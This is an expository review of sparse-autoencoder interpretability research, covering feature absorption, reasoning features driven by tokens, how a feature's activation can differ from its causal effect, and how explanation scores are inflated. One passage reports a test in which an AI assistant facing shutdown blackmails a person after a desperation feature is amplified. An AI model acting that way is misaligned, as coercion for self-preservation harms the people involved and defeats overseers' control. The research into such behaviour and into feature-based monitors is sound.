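Researchers know the cause of one kind of miss. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word. For each letter, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The probes showed whether those numbers contained information about the word's first letter.

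SAE feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though a probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

Feature 1085 also carried the information about the first letter. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activity. The researchers set features to zero one at a time and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. On "short", setting feature 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the part of the feature's direction that matched the probe before setting it to zero.

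The researchers call this feature absorption, and it follows from the way SAEs learn. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. On "short", the model's activity is s + w. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, with a total of

1 + 1 = 2

An SAE whose second feature points along (s + w)/√2 needs a single activation of

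√2 ≈ 1.41

Both solutions rebuild the activity perfectly, but training penalises the total, so it favours the second solution, which has the lower total. That solution works only if the general feature is zero on "short", because otherwise the SAE would add s twice. The general feature therefore comes to mean "starts with S, except for the word short".

Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation with four properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE learned a separate feature for each. They then made one property, present in 5 percent of inputs, occur only with another, present in 25 percent. The feature for the more common property now fired only when the rarer one was absent, so its sensitivity was 80 percent. Its specificity was still perfect, so every top activating example would have supported the label.

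Absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting, in which several features divide a concept between them. For example, one SAE had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", and a reader can find both and combine them. With absorption, the exceptions look arbitrary, and the dashboard for "short" doesn't show that the feature also carries information about first letters.

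To measure how common absorption is, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of a letter's main features were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature had a much larger effect on the spelling than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features per token. The count is probably too low because it excludes cases where several features jointly produce the effect or the main feature fires weakly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

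Unlike generated text, the probe in this study shows that the model had the information at the word the feature missed. But a probe needs labelled examples, which are easy to get for first letters and hard to get for most concepts.

Researchers have tried to prevent absorption by changing how SAEs learn. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the model's activity on its own, which recovered the general features in a simulation like Chanin and colleagues'. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to training penalties computed separately for each input, and reports that rewarding consistency across inputs reduces it. But in Tian and colleagues' tests of seven SAE designs, the features of Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as the dictionary grew.

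The reverse can happen as well. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for cases where one general feature, such as "fruit", replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. It calculates that this becomes the cheaper solution when the sparsity penalty exceeds

λ = α² · k / (k − 1)

where k is the number of specific concepts active at once and α is the size of what distinguishes each from the general one. The general feature saves k − 1 penalties and leaves an error of α² for each of the k concepts. In that case "fruit" would be the right label, but no feature would tell an apple from a pear.

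In simulations for *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), some features that fired on a concept by itself became inactive when the input combined it with another concept, even when the two weren't a general concept and a specific case of it. The effect was mild and occurred mostly in small dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The best SAE design detected them with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. Letting more features fire at once raised sensitivity but lowered specificity.

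### Inserting the words without the reasoning

A feature can be very sensitive and still have the wrong label if it responds to words that accompany the concept. A language model's step-by-step reasoning is a good test case because it is full of phrases such as "wait" and "first, I need to". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that seem to represent reasoning.

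They chose candidates by comparison, as earlier studies had done. They took 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 from the Pile, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation on each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The researchers took the top 100 features as candidates. They repeated this for 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. One dataset contained difficult mathematics problems and the other general questions.

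Next they tested whether words alone could raise a candidate feature's activation. They found the tokens on which the feature was most active in the reasoning texts, then inserted a few of them into texts from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting short sequences. For each feature, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and kept the result from the method with the largest effect.

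| Effect of inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates, by combination | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | 26% |

The paper's main finding is that 45 to 90 percent of candidates activated after a few tokens were inserted, but that range includes candidates with small effects. If activations follow a bell curve, an effect size (d) of 0.2 means the average altered text activates the feature more strongly than 58 percent of unaltered texts do. For a d of 0.8, the figure is 79 percent. Even the small effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero.

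The result also depends on the model. In two Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 percent of candidates showed a large effect, and 44 to 57 percent showed a negligible one.

A higher average also doesn't mean that the inserted words fully imitate reasoning. In one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, candidate features averaged 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe the last two averages as equal, but the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the typical feature rose less than halfway to its level on reasoning text.

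Token injection shows that certain words can raise a feature's activation in text without reasoning, but not that the feature ignores reasoning. For example, a feature that added 1 to its activation for the word "wait" and 1 for a logical step would also respond to the inserted word. The test would classify it as driven by tokens, even though half of its response to a typical reasoning text came from the reasoning.

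### How much of the activity falls on a few tokens

Ma and colleagues also calculated each candidate's token concentration, the share of its total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. Across the 14 combinations, between 30 and 78 percent of candidates had a concentration above one half. Token concentration is easy to compute because it needs no new text, and a high value is a reason to doubt an abstract label.

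But concentration doesn't predict well what happens when those tokens appear elsewhere. In six of the seven layers tested, inserted tokens had a smaller average effect on candidates from the reasoning dataset with the higher average concentration. One layer of the smaller Gemma 3 model had the lowest concentration on the mathematics dataset, at 0.40, yet inserted tokens had at least a small effect on 90 percent of its candidates.

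A feature can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a feature might fire almost entirely on "so", but only when "so" introduces a valid conclusion. Its concentration would be high, but it would respond little to an inserted "so". Another feature might respond strongly to each of several hundred planning words, so its concentration on any one of them would be low.

### Keeping the reasoning and changing the words

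For the candidates that hardly responded to inserted tokens, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. It studied a feature's strongest tokens and passages, proposed what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of text:

- text without reasoning that fits the proposed pattern, which counted if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning samples;
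- paraphrases of the strongest reasoning passages that keep the meaning but change the wording, which counted if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum.

Gemini ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. It analysed 248 features from the 14 combinations and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature fired on "First, I need to" when the speaker was coring an apple or catching their breath after running to work. Another fired on words such as "separately" and "individually", including in instructions for packing china. A third fired on a passage that worked out how many stickers Jane had left after giving away 4 of her 7, but not on a paraphrase that did the same subtraction without "I need to".

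Other examples are less clear. One text that was supposed to contain no reasoning sets out to answer a question about sourdough by working out which biological processes matter, which is arguably a plan for reasoning. Another passage does reason about where ethical problems with AI might arise, but its paraphrase keeps only the topic and drops the reasoning steps, stating that the risks are greatest during data collection. Gemini wrote the texts and also made the final judgment, whereas Tian and colleagues had people judge their passages blind.

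The search also tests whether counterexamples exist, not how common they are. Three counterexamples in as many as 50 attempts would be enough for a feature to fail, so a feature with 95 percent specificity and sensitivity on ordinary text might fail. It would be useful to run the same search on features with undisputed labels, such as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature. If those failed almost as often, the result of zero out of 248 would reflect the strictness of the test more than anything about reasoning features.

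### When words and reasoning belong together

Ma and colleagues warn against treating words and reasoning as alternatives. People and models express reasoning in language, so a word like "wait" may be part of how a model revises its reasoning. They claim that when a simple cue and a complicated behaviour occur together, SAE training favours representing the cue.

Their argument is a simplified model in which the activity on reasoning text is

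h = a·v + b·g

where v is one fixed direction for the cue, and g is random variation spread evenly over many other directions, standing for the many ways to express the same reasoning. With a sparsity penalty λ, the best code shrinks every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and removes any that are smaller than that. Suppose a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and g covers 100 directions. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.75. The typical coefficient for the rest is only 0.1, so nearly all of them disappear, and about 0.24 percent of their squared activity survives. This happens even if the dictionary contains every direction needed, so the cause differs from absorption.

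The theoretical model shows that such a bias is possible, but it assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, an SAE could represent that direction as efficiently as the cue. Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation for their experiments, and they don't rule out features that respond to both words and reasoning, or reasoning that many features represent together. Their tests also concern reasoning that is visible in the text. A language model may carry out a computation without writing down any steps, and a feature involved in it could fail every test based on how the text is worded.

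The failure may also be specific to SAEs that read one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains SAEs on longer chunks of text and tests them on reasoning without its usual cues and on text that has the cues but no reasoning. It reports that its averaged-chunk version detects the reasoning without the cues and rejects the text that has only the cues. If other researchers confirm this on texts they write themselves, Ma and colleagues' study should be read as a finding about the unit of text an SAE reads, since a single token may be too small to show an argument.

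## Can features with similar examples do different things in the model?

A feature can fire on the texts you would expect and still have a surprising effect on the model's output, or almost none. Its top activating examples show when it is active, but its effect depends on other weights. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two features whose dashboards both suggested "green". Inhibiting one changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass, but inhibiting the other didn't.

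### Why activation doesn't determine effect

An SAE feature's top examples depend on its input weights w, which determine its activation f. The feature's effect also depends on its direction d, because it adds f·d to the model's activity. In an SAE, w and d usually point in similar directions because the SAE rebuilds the activity it takes as input, but they can differ more in a transcoder, which doesn't rebuild its input.

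The promoted tokens on a dashboard do depend on d, but they cover only the direct route from the feature to the output. Later layers also respond to d. Take a later feature with weights w′ and direction d′, and let u be the output weights for the token "green". If the later feature is active, raising f by 1 changes the logit of "green" by roughly

d·u + (d·w′)(d′·u)

plus a similar term for every other active later feature. Suppose that features A and B fire on the same texts and both have d·u = 0.1, so their dashboards look alike. If d·w′ is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and d′·u is 2, the change is 0.1 for A and 1.1 for B.

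### Two features for "green"

Anthropic's pair of features came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can add to several later layers. The researchers asked the model for the colour of grass in one word. Both features came from similar middle layers and were active on the same token of the question. Their top examples were code involving the colour green, and all the tokens they promoted were related to green.

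The researchers then inhibited each feature by multiplying its activation by a negative number. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting feature A left it at "Green".

Features A and B connect to different later features, which helps explain why they do different things. A connects mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as one that predicts the next digits of a code. B connects to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore tested A by asking the model for the hexadecimal value of green. Inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

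Feature A therefore affects the output, but someone who had tested it only on the grass question would have concluded that it does nothing. A complete comparison would also require testing whether inhibiting feature B changes the hexadecimal answer.

### Finding the connections that matter

Each feature connects to every later feature, and its largest connections aren't always the important ones. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature in a one-layer model that responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but whose largest output weights are for tokens in Arabic script. The researchers measured how much each weight changed the model's predictions on real text, and found that the Arabic-script weights either did very little or made the predictions worse.

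Such connections are called interference weights. The model has to fit millions of connections through a list of only 256 numbers, so it can't set each one independently. Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect barely changed the model's accuracy. For some features, such as one for Chinese text, the largest weights were also useful. A dashboard's list of promoted tokens is ranked by the size of these output weights, so it may be informative for one feature and misleading for another.

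To filter out interference, Anthropic ranked later features by target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For an earlier feature i and a later feature j, this is

TWERA = (dᵢ·wⱼ) · E[fᵢfⱼ] / E[fⱼ]

where E is an average over the tokens of a dataset. The first factor is the raw connection weight. The fraction is the average activation of feature i, counting each token in proportion to how active feature j is on it. If the raw weight is 5 but the two features are never active together, the score is 0. If the raw weight is 0.5 and the weighted average is 4, the score is 2.

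This adjustment misses connections where one feature stops a later one from firing. The two are rarely active together, so the connection scores close to zero however important it is. The formula also leaves out effects that pass through the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. Because the averages come from a dataset, a different dataset could produce a different ranking.

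### Predicting which feature will steer

The researchers collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 features. Within each group, the dashboards looked alike, but inhibiting only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one, and varied the information it received. To cancel out any effect of the order of presentation, they placed the correct feature in each position twice. The score is the normalised rank,

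(rank given to the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for guessing.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples alone were barely better than guessing for picking out the correct feature from a group of four. Adding the promoted tokens hardly helped, and adding downstream features helped more, though still modestly. The correct feature's average rank was 2.5 with guessing, 2.4 with top examples, and 2.1 with all three kinds of information.

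The sample is also small. If Opus ranked each group much the same way each time, there are only about ten independent results, and the average score from guessing would have a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best score differs from 0.5 by only slightly more than that. Comparing the four conditions is somewhat safer because they all used the same groups. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, as it does its notes on the bomb features.

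The researchers also chose the groups because their members looked alike, so the score of 0.457 doesn't mean top examples are nearly useless for telling ordinary features apart. In one group, three features seemed to be about blue, and the question was what colour a sapphire is. The first connected to features for naming the colour blue, and inhibiting it changed the answer to "red". The second connected to features for the red, green and blue values that computers use to describe colours. The third was a general colour feature whose top examples weren't specific to blue, so a careful reader could have ruled it out from the examples.

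### Discussing desperation and acting on it

The same team used downstream features to choose among several features related to desperation. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Only one of the features had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Raising that feature's activation led the model to blackmail, but raising the others did not.

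This is a more demanding use of the method than the colour questions, since someone auditing a model would want to know which of several similar features to watch. But it's a single scenario, and although steering shows that the feature can produce blackmail when a researcher increases its activation, the feature may not be responsible when a model blackmails without intervention.

### Whether a feature has one effect

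A feature's connections can also produce different effects in different contexts, because different later features are active in each. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). It studies three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features.

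For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. They ran the rest of the model twice on each context, once with the SAE's full reconstruction and once with the feature removed from it, and subtracted one set of logits from the other. Removing the feature always subtracts some multiple of the same direction d, so if the logit changes differ in direction between contexts, that difference arises in the later layers.

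They then scaled each change to length 1 and calculated the average similarity between pairs of contexts:

C = (|S|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of contexts and S is the sum of the scaled changes. If every change points the same way, C is 1. If five out of ten changes point one way and five point the opposite way, S is zero and C is −0.11. Features whose changes didn't share one direction went through further tests, for example of whether the changes lay within a few directions.

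The study compared two kinds of feature. The first kind came from a task about which country a city is in, and the second from tasks in which the model had to copy words, apply made-up rules or translate. These are the totals for the three SAEs, leaving out features with fewer than eight usable contexts:

| Pattern of effects | Country features | Copying, rule and translation features |
|---|---|---|
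| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1%) |
| A few directions | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1%) |
| Opposite directions or separate clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Spread over many directions | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No pattern identified | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |

Features in the second column can still matter a lot. In one task, the model had to find certain trigger words in a prompt and give the label that earlier examples had attached to them. Removing nine features from one SAE lowered accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94 percent on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that such features support an operation rather than a particular answer. A feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it has no fixed list of promoted tokens.

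The table shows less clearly how unstable the effects of ordinary features are. More than half of the features matched none of the patterns, and the researchers warn against extending their claims to these. The selection procedure is also loose. In one SAE, it picked 12,900 features as country features, a fifth of the dictionary, and it's hard to believe that so many represent countries. In the other two SAEs, it picked 4 and 6 percent.

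FEGA also compares changes across the whole vocabulary, which is stricter than many uses require. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 1, but also changes other logits by a total length of 2, in a direction that varies with the context. The similarity between two contexts would be only

1 / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

although a researcher could rely on the feature to make "France" less likely.

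### Removing the feature for a single word

Features that respond to one word should be the easiest to test, because the output to check is obvious. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, set such features to zero wherever they were active and measured the change in the word's logit. As a control, they did the same to other features of similar strength from the same SAE. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for the number of tests.

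A word's feature does affect the word's logit, but often only weakly. Removing a feature for a number or digit lowered the token's logit by 0.52 on average, which cuts its odds against any token whose logit didn't change by about 41 percent. For ordinary nouns, which made up half of the features, the drop was 0.06, which cuts the odds by about 6 percent.

The choice of features also favoured finding an effect. Cho and colleagues chose them by whether the direction d resembled the model's own vector for a word, not by their top examples. When they repeated the comparison with controls matched on this resemblance, the result held in eight of nine cases. Also, a logit concerns the next token, so if a feature fires on the word itself, the experiment measures whether the model predicts the same word again. The feature may matter more for predicting what follows.

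The effect also depended on the feature's layer. With one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 for features in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 for those in the last quarter. Removing early features had less effect on the word's logit but disrupted the layers in between more. Two features for the same word could therefore have the same top examples but affect the model differently.

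Features with similar top activating examples can have different effects, even in the same model. Cho and colleagues found 627 matching pairs of features for the same word across two Gemma models, with one feature in each pair from a GemmaScope SAE and the other from a BatchTopK SAE. Removing the BatchTopK feature tended to disrupt later layers more than removing the GemmaScope one, with a moderate effect size of 0.36.

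In a third kind, LlamaScope, removing a feature made little difference to the word's rank when the researchers read predictions directly from the same layer. The word stayed within twice its earlier rank for 96 to 98 percent of features, compared with 62 to 71 percent for GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models. The paper attributes this to how the SAEs were trained. But the main LlamaScope results come from Llama-based models and the others from Gemma models, so differences between the models could explain some of the gap.

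Whatever the cause, a high figure suggests that other features supply the same information. If removing one feature seems to change nothing, other features may have the same effect, and removing them all together could change the output.

### Do better-explained SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with higher explanation scores are also better for steering, as we would expect if a good explanation were a reliable guide to a feature's effect. They trained 90 SAEs for three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

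They gave each SAE two scores. The interpretability score measures how well explanations predict which new passages activate the features. For the steering score, they steered the model with each feature while it answered instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept in the feature's description, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores zero. Each SAE's score covers 100 features, and they chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

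The SAEs' rankings by interpretability score and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were unrelated.

Some of this may come from sparsity, which can affect both scores. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 for those with about 520.

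Wang and colleagues tested whether features that don't steer at all were obscuring a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering. They amplified each feature, measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed, and kept the features with large changes. This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, but the correlation fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The selection itself could have weakened the correlation, though. The researchers tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, and picking the best of several noisy results makes the ranking depend partly on luck.

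The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show whether a well-explained feature steers better than a badly explained one from the same SAE, which is what someone choosing a feature from a dashboard would need to know.

### One explanation, two claims

The explanations could still be right despite these results. "The colour green" can be a good description of when Anthropic's feature A fires, even though inhibiting A doesn't change the model's output about grass. It misleads only when someone also uses it to predict the feature's effect. Wang and colleagues similarly expect readable descriptions to remain useful for tasks such as filtering data, and object only to choosing SAEs by their explanation scores.

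How much the gap matters depends on the task. Someone who wants to find texts about green can use feature A without knowing what it does, as long as its specificity and sensitivity are high. Someone who wants to change the model's answers needs evidence about the feature's effects. Explaining how the model reached an answer requires evidence about both activation and effects, because a feature belongs in the explanation only if it was active and its activity affected the answer. For a safety monitor that detects a topic, activation is enough, but a monitor meant to warn that a model is about to act out of desperation would raise many false alarms if it used a feature for discussing desperation.

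Claims about when a feature fires and what it does are still worth checking against each other, because evidence about its effect can correct the account of when it fires. In the sapphire example, the second feature's top examples seemed to be about blue until the researchers saw that it connected to features for red, green and blue values. They then reread the examples and concluded that these were about the three colours as a group.

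A second label describing a feature's effect would sometimes be hard to write. For a feature that makes the model say "green", listing the promoted tokens may be enough. But if Hoang and colleagues are right about copying features, no list of tokens can describe them, because the token they promote changes with the prompt. An accurate label would have to name the operation, such as "repeats the word that came next last time". To check that label, a researcher would need to change the earlier word and see whether the output changes with it.

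## Which automatic checks detect a misleading explanation?

An automatic check can detect a wrong explanation only if it includes inputs where the mistake would show. An explanation that fits only a feature's top examples fails once the test includes inputs that activate the feature more weakly. An overly broad explanation fails only if the test includes inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature, and the most common scoring methods rarely include such inputs.

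### Why the maximum isn't enough

Reading the top examples more carefully can't replace such a test. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. They proved that knowing where a function has its maximum lets you reliably predict its other values only for an extremely small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general.

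A simplified version of the problem shows why. Suppose a unit's activation f is never negative and reaches its highest value, M, at the input x*. For any other input x, this tells us only that

0 ≤ f(x) ≤ M

Knowing how fast the activation can change helps close to the maximum. If moving a distance of 1 changes f by at most L, then

f(x) ≥ M − L · (distance from x to x*)

With M = 10 and L = 2, the activation is at least 8 at a distance of 1, but it could be anything from 0 to 10 at a distance of 5.

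Linear functions are an exception, because their highest and lowest points on a sphere determine them completely. Apart from the ReLU, an SAE feature is a linear function of the model's internal activity. But that activity isn't a linear function of the text a dashboard shows. The theorem covers what top examples can guarantee, not how often they mislead in practice. Someone who controls a model can also make a unit's top examples misleading on purpose.

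### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The usual scores treat an explanation as a prediction of when the feature fires. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons, a language model reads the explanation and predicts the activation on every token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a useless prediction. Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test a few of the passages that activate the feature most strongly, mixed with random ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that this biases the score. A random passage seldom activates a rare feature, so the test contains few weak activations, and an explanation that fits only the top examples can score well.

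Detection is a simpler task, in which a language model uses the explanation to predict which passages in a batch activate the feature. One yes-or-no answer per passage takes little enough compute to test passages from every level of activation. However, because the answers apply to whole passages, an explanation can misidentify the word that activates the feature without losing any points.

Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the tokens that activate a feature. A language model reads passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues made the wrong marks by choosing random inactive tokens in passages where the feature does fire. If a feature fires on the word "touchdown" and its label is "American football", the label does well on detection but poorly on fuzzing, because "quarterback" fits the label just as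 well. But every passage in this test activates the feature, so fuzzing can't reveal passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

The three scores agree only partly. Across about 600 features, the rank correlation was 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation, and 0.44 between detection and simulation.

None of them checks a claim about the feature's effect on the output. For this, Paulo and colleagues proposed an intervention score. The model writes text with and without a change to the feature, and a second language model estimates how probable the explanation is after reading each text:

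score = average of [log p(explanation | changed text) − log p(explanation | ordinary text)]

They compare these scores only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention makes a model produce the same words every time, and that output is easy to describe whatever the feature is. This way, they found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model use words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

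### How easy negatives inflate a score

A detection score depends heavily on the inactive passages in the test. Suppose a feature fires only on passages about tight ends, a position in American football, but its label is "American football". One passage in 200 is about American football, and one in 5,000 mentions a tight end. The feature's sensitivity is therefore

(1/5,000) / (1/200) = 4%

so it misses 96 percent of the passages that fit the label.

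Now test the label on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't, with a judge who applies the label perfectly. All 50 activating passages are about football, so the judge gets those right. The score depends on how many of the others are also about football:

| Source of the 50 inactive passages | Number about football | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.24 on average | 99.8% |
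| Half random, half football without tight ends | about 25 | 75% |
| Football without tight ends | 50 | 50% |

With random text, 79 percent of tests would contain no inactive football passage, and the label would get a perfect score.

In general, if s is the share of activating passages in the test that fit the label, and q is the share of inactive ones that fit it, a perfect judge's accuracy is

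(s + 1 − q) / 2

When the inactive passages are chosen at random, q can't be much higher than the concept's frequency in the dataset. If a label fits 1 percent of all text, being too broad can therefore lower its score by only about half a percentage point, even if the feature is inactive on nearly every passage that fits.

Detection is much better at catching labels that are too narrow, provided the activating texts come from the feature's whole range. For example, if the feature that fires on prices and on animals were labeled "the price of animals", only 5.3 percent of the texts that activate it would fit the label. The accuracy would be 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. The same label would score 100 percent if the test used only the top activating texts.

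Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of non-activating examples needs further work. Using near misses, such as football passages that don't mention tight ends, is an obvious improvement, but it makes scores harder to compare. In the table, for example, the same label for the same feature scores both 75 and 50 percent. Scores for two features are comparable only if each feature's near misses are equally similar to its activating examples.

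### FADE's four scores

*FADE*, the framework by Puri and colleagues, gives an explanation four separate scores.

| Score | What researchers do | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Have a language model write texts from the explanation, and compare their activations with those of ordinary texts | The explanation leaves out the real trigger |
| Responsiveness | Have a language model pick out ordinary texts that express the concept, and check whether they activate the feature more than others do | The feature doesn't follow the concept in ordinary text |
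| Purity | Rank ordinary texts by activation, and check whether the highest ones express the concept | Unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly |
| Faithfulness | Steer the feature and look for the concept in the model's output | The feature doesn't promote the concept |

Clarity would flag the "American football" label, because few texts a language model writes about football would mention tight ends. It shares the weaknesses of other tests that use generated text, such as a bias toward typical wording.

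As van der Ben and colleagues describe the purity score, a language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the researchers discard the texts rated 1. They then go down the ranking from the strongest activation. At each text that expresses the concept, they note the share of texts so far that do, and they average these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four texts express the concept, purity is

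(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92

Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly when a concept is rare. Suppose 10 texts in 10,000 express the concept, and 100 unrelated texts activate the feature more strongly than any of them. Each of the 10 still ranks above 99 percent of the unrelated texts, so the feature seems very responsive, but its purity is only 5 percent.

Purity depends on the order of the activations, so it can be high even when a label is too narrow. The price-and-animal feature is most active on texts with both properties, so all the texts that fit "the price of animals" rank first. That label gets a purity of 100 percent, although it fits few of the feature's firings. Its clarity and responsiveness would also be close to perfect. A detection test on activations of every strength would reveal the mistake that these three FADE scores would miss.

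Low faithfulness doesn't prove that a label is wrong about when the feature fires, because a feature may promote something different from what activates it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes. They compared the two for 215 features whose descriptions had both passed their tests. In 63.7 percent of cases, the two concepts were related but different. For example, one feature fires on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In another 7 percent, the researchers found no supported connection. These categories are somewhat subjective, and two people who independently sorted 40 features agreed on 70 percent of them.

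### Searching for counterexamples

Liu and colleagues produced these descriptions with an agent, a language model that decides for itself which test to run next. To find out what activates a feature, it follows these steps:

1. Propose a description from some initial evidence.
2. Write prompts that fit the description and should activate the feature, and near misses that fall just outside it and shouldn't.
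3. Run both sets through the model under study. Coverage is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of near misses that don't.
4. If either is low, revise the description, write harder near misses or collect more evidence.

The agent repeats this for up to ten rounds and keeps the best result. Liu and colleagues' test on near misses comes from *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, NeurIPS 2025).

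The Input score combines the two shares:

2 · coverage · rejection / (coverage + rejection)

This check would catch both of the invented mistakes. With typical football passages as prompts, "American football" would have coverage of about 4 percent and an Input score of at most 8 percent. "The price of animals" would have coverage of 100 percent, but its Input score would be zero because near misses that mention a price without an animal, or an animal without a price, would all activate the feature.

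On 100 features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the agent's descriptions had an Input score of 91.4 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for SAGE, an earlier agent. Part of this lead may exist because the new agent revises its descriptions to improve this same score. A general-purpose coding agent without a spending limit reached 94.0 percent on 25 features, but it used about 18 times as many tokens.

### Probing with short texts

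The agent can start from Neuronpedia's examples or make its own. To make its own, it puts each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary right after the start-of-text marker and records which ones activate the feature. It can then repeat the scan with other words before each token.

| Initial evidence | Input score at first | Input score after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's examples | 82.1% | 91.4% |
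| Short texts | 72.7% | 88.5% |

Short texts led to a larger gain (15.8 points compared with 9.3), but their score was lower both before and after. Their final boundary rejection was slightly higher (92.6 compared with 91.2 percent), and their coverage was lower (84.8 compared with 91.6 percent). For a single feature, the scans process 87 percent fewer tokens than the corpus pass behind a Neuronpedia dashboard, but for all 100 features they processed 86 percent more, because one corpus pass covers every feature.

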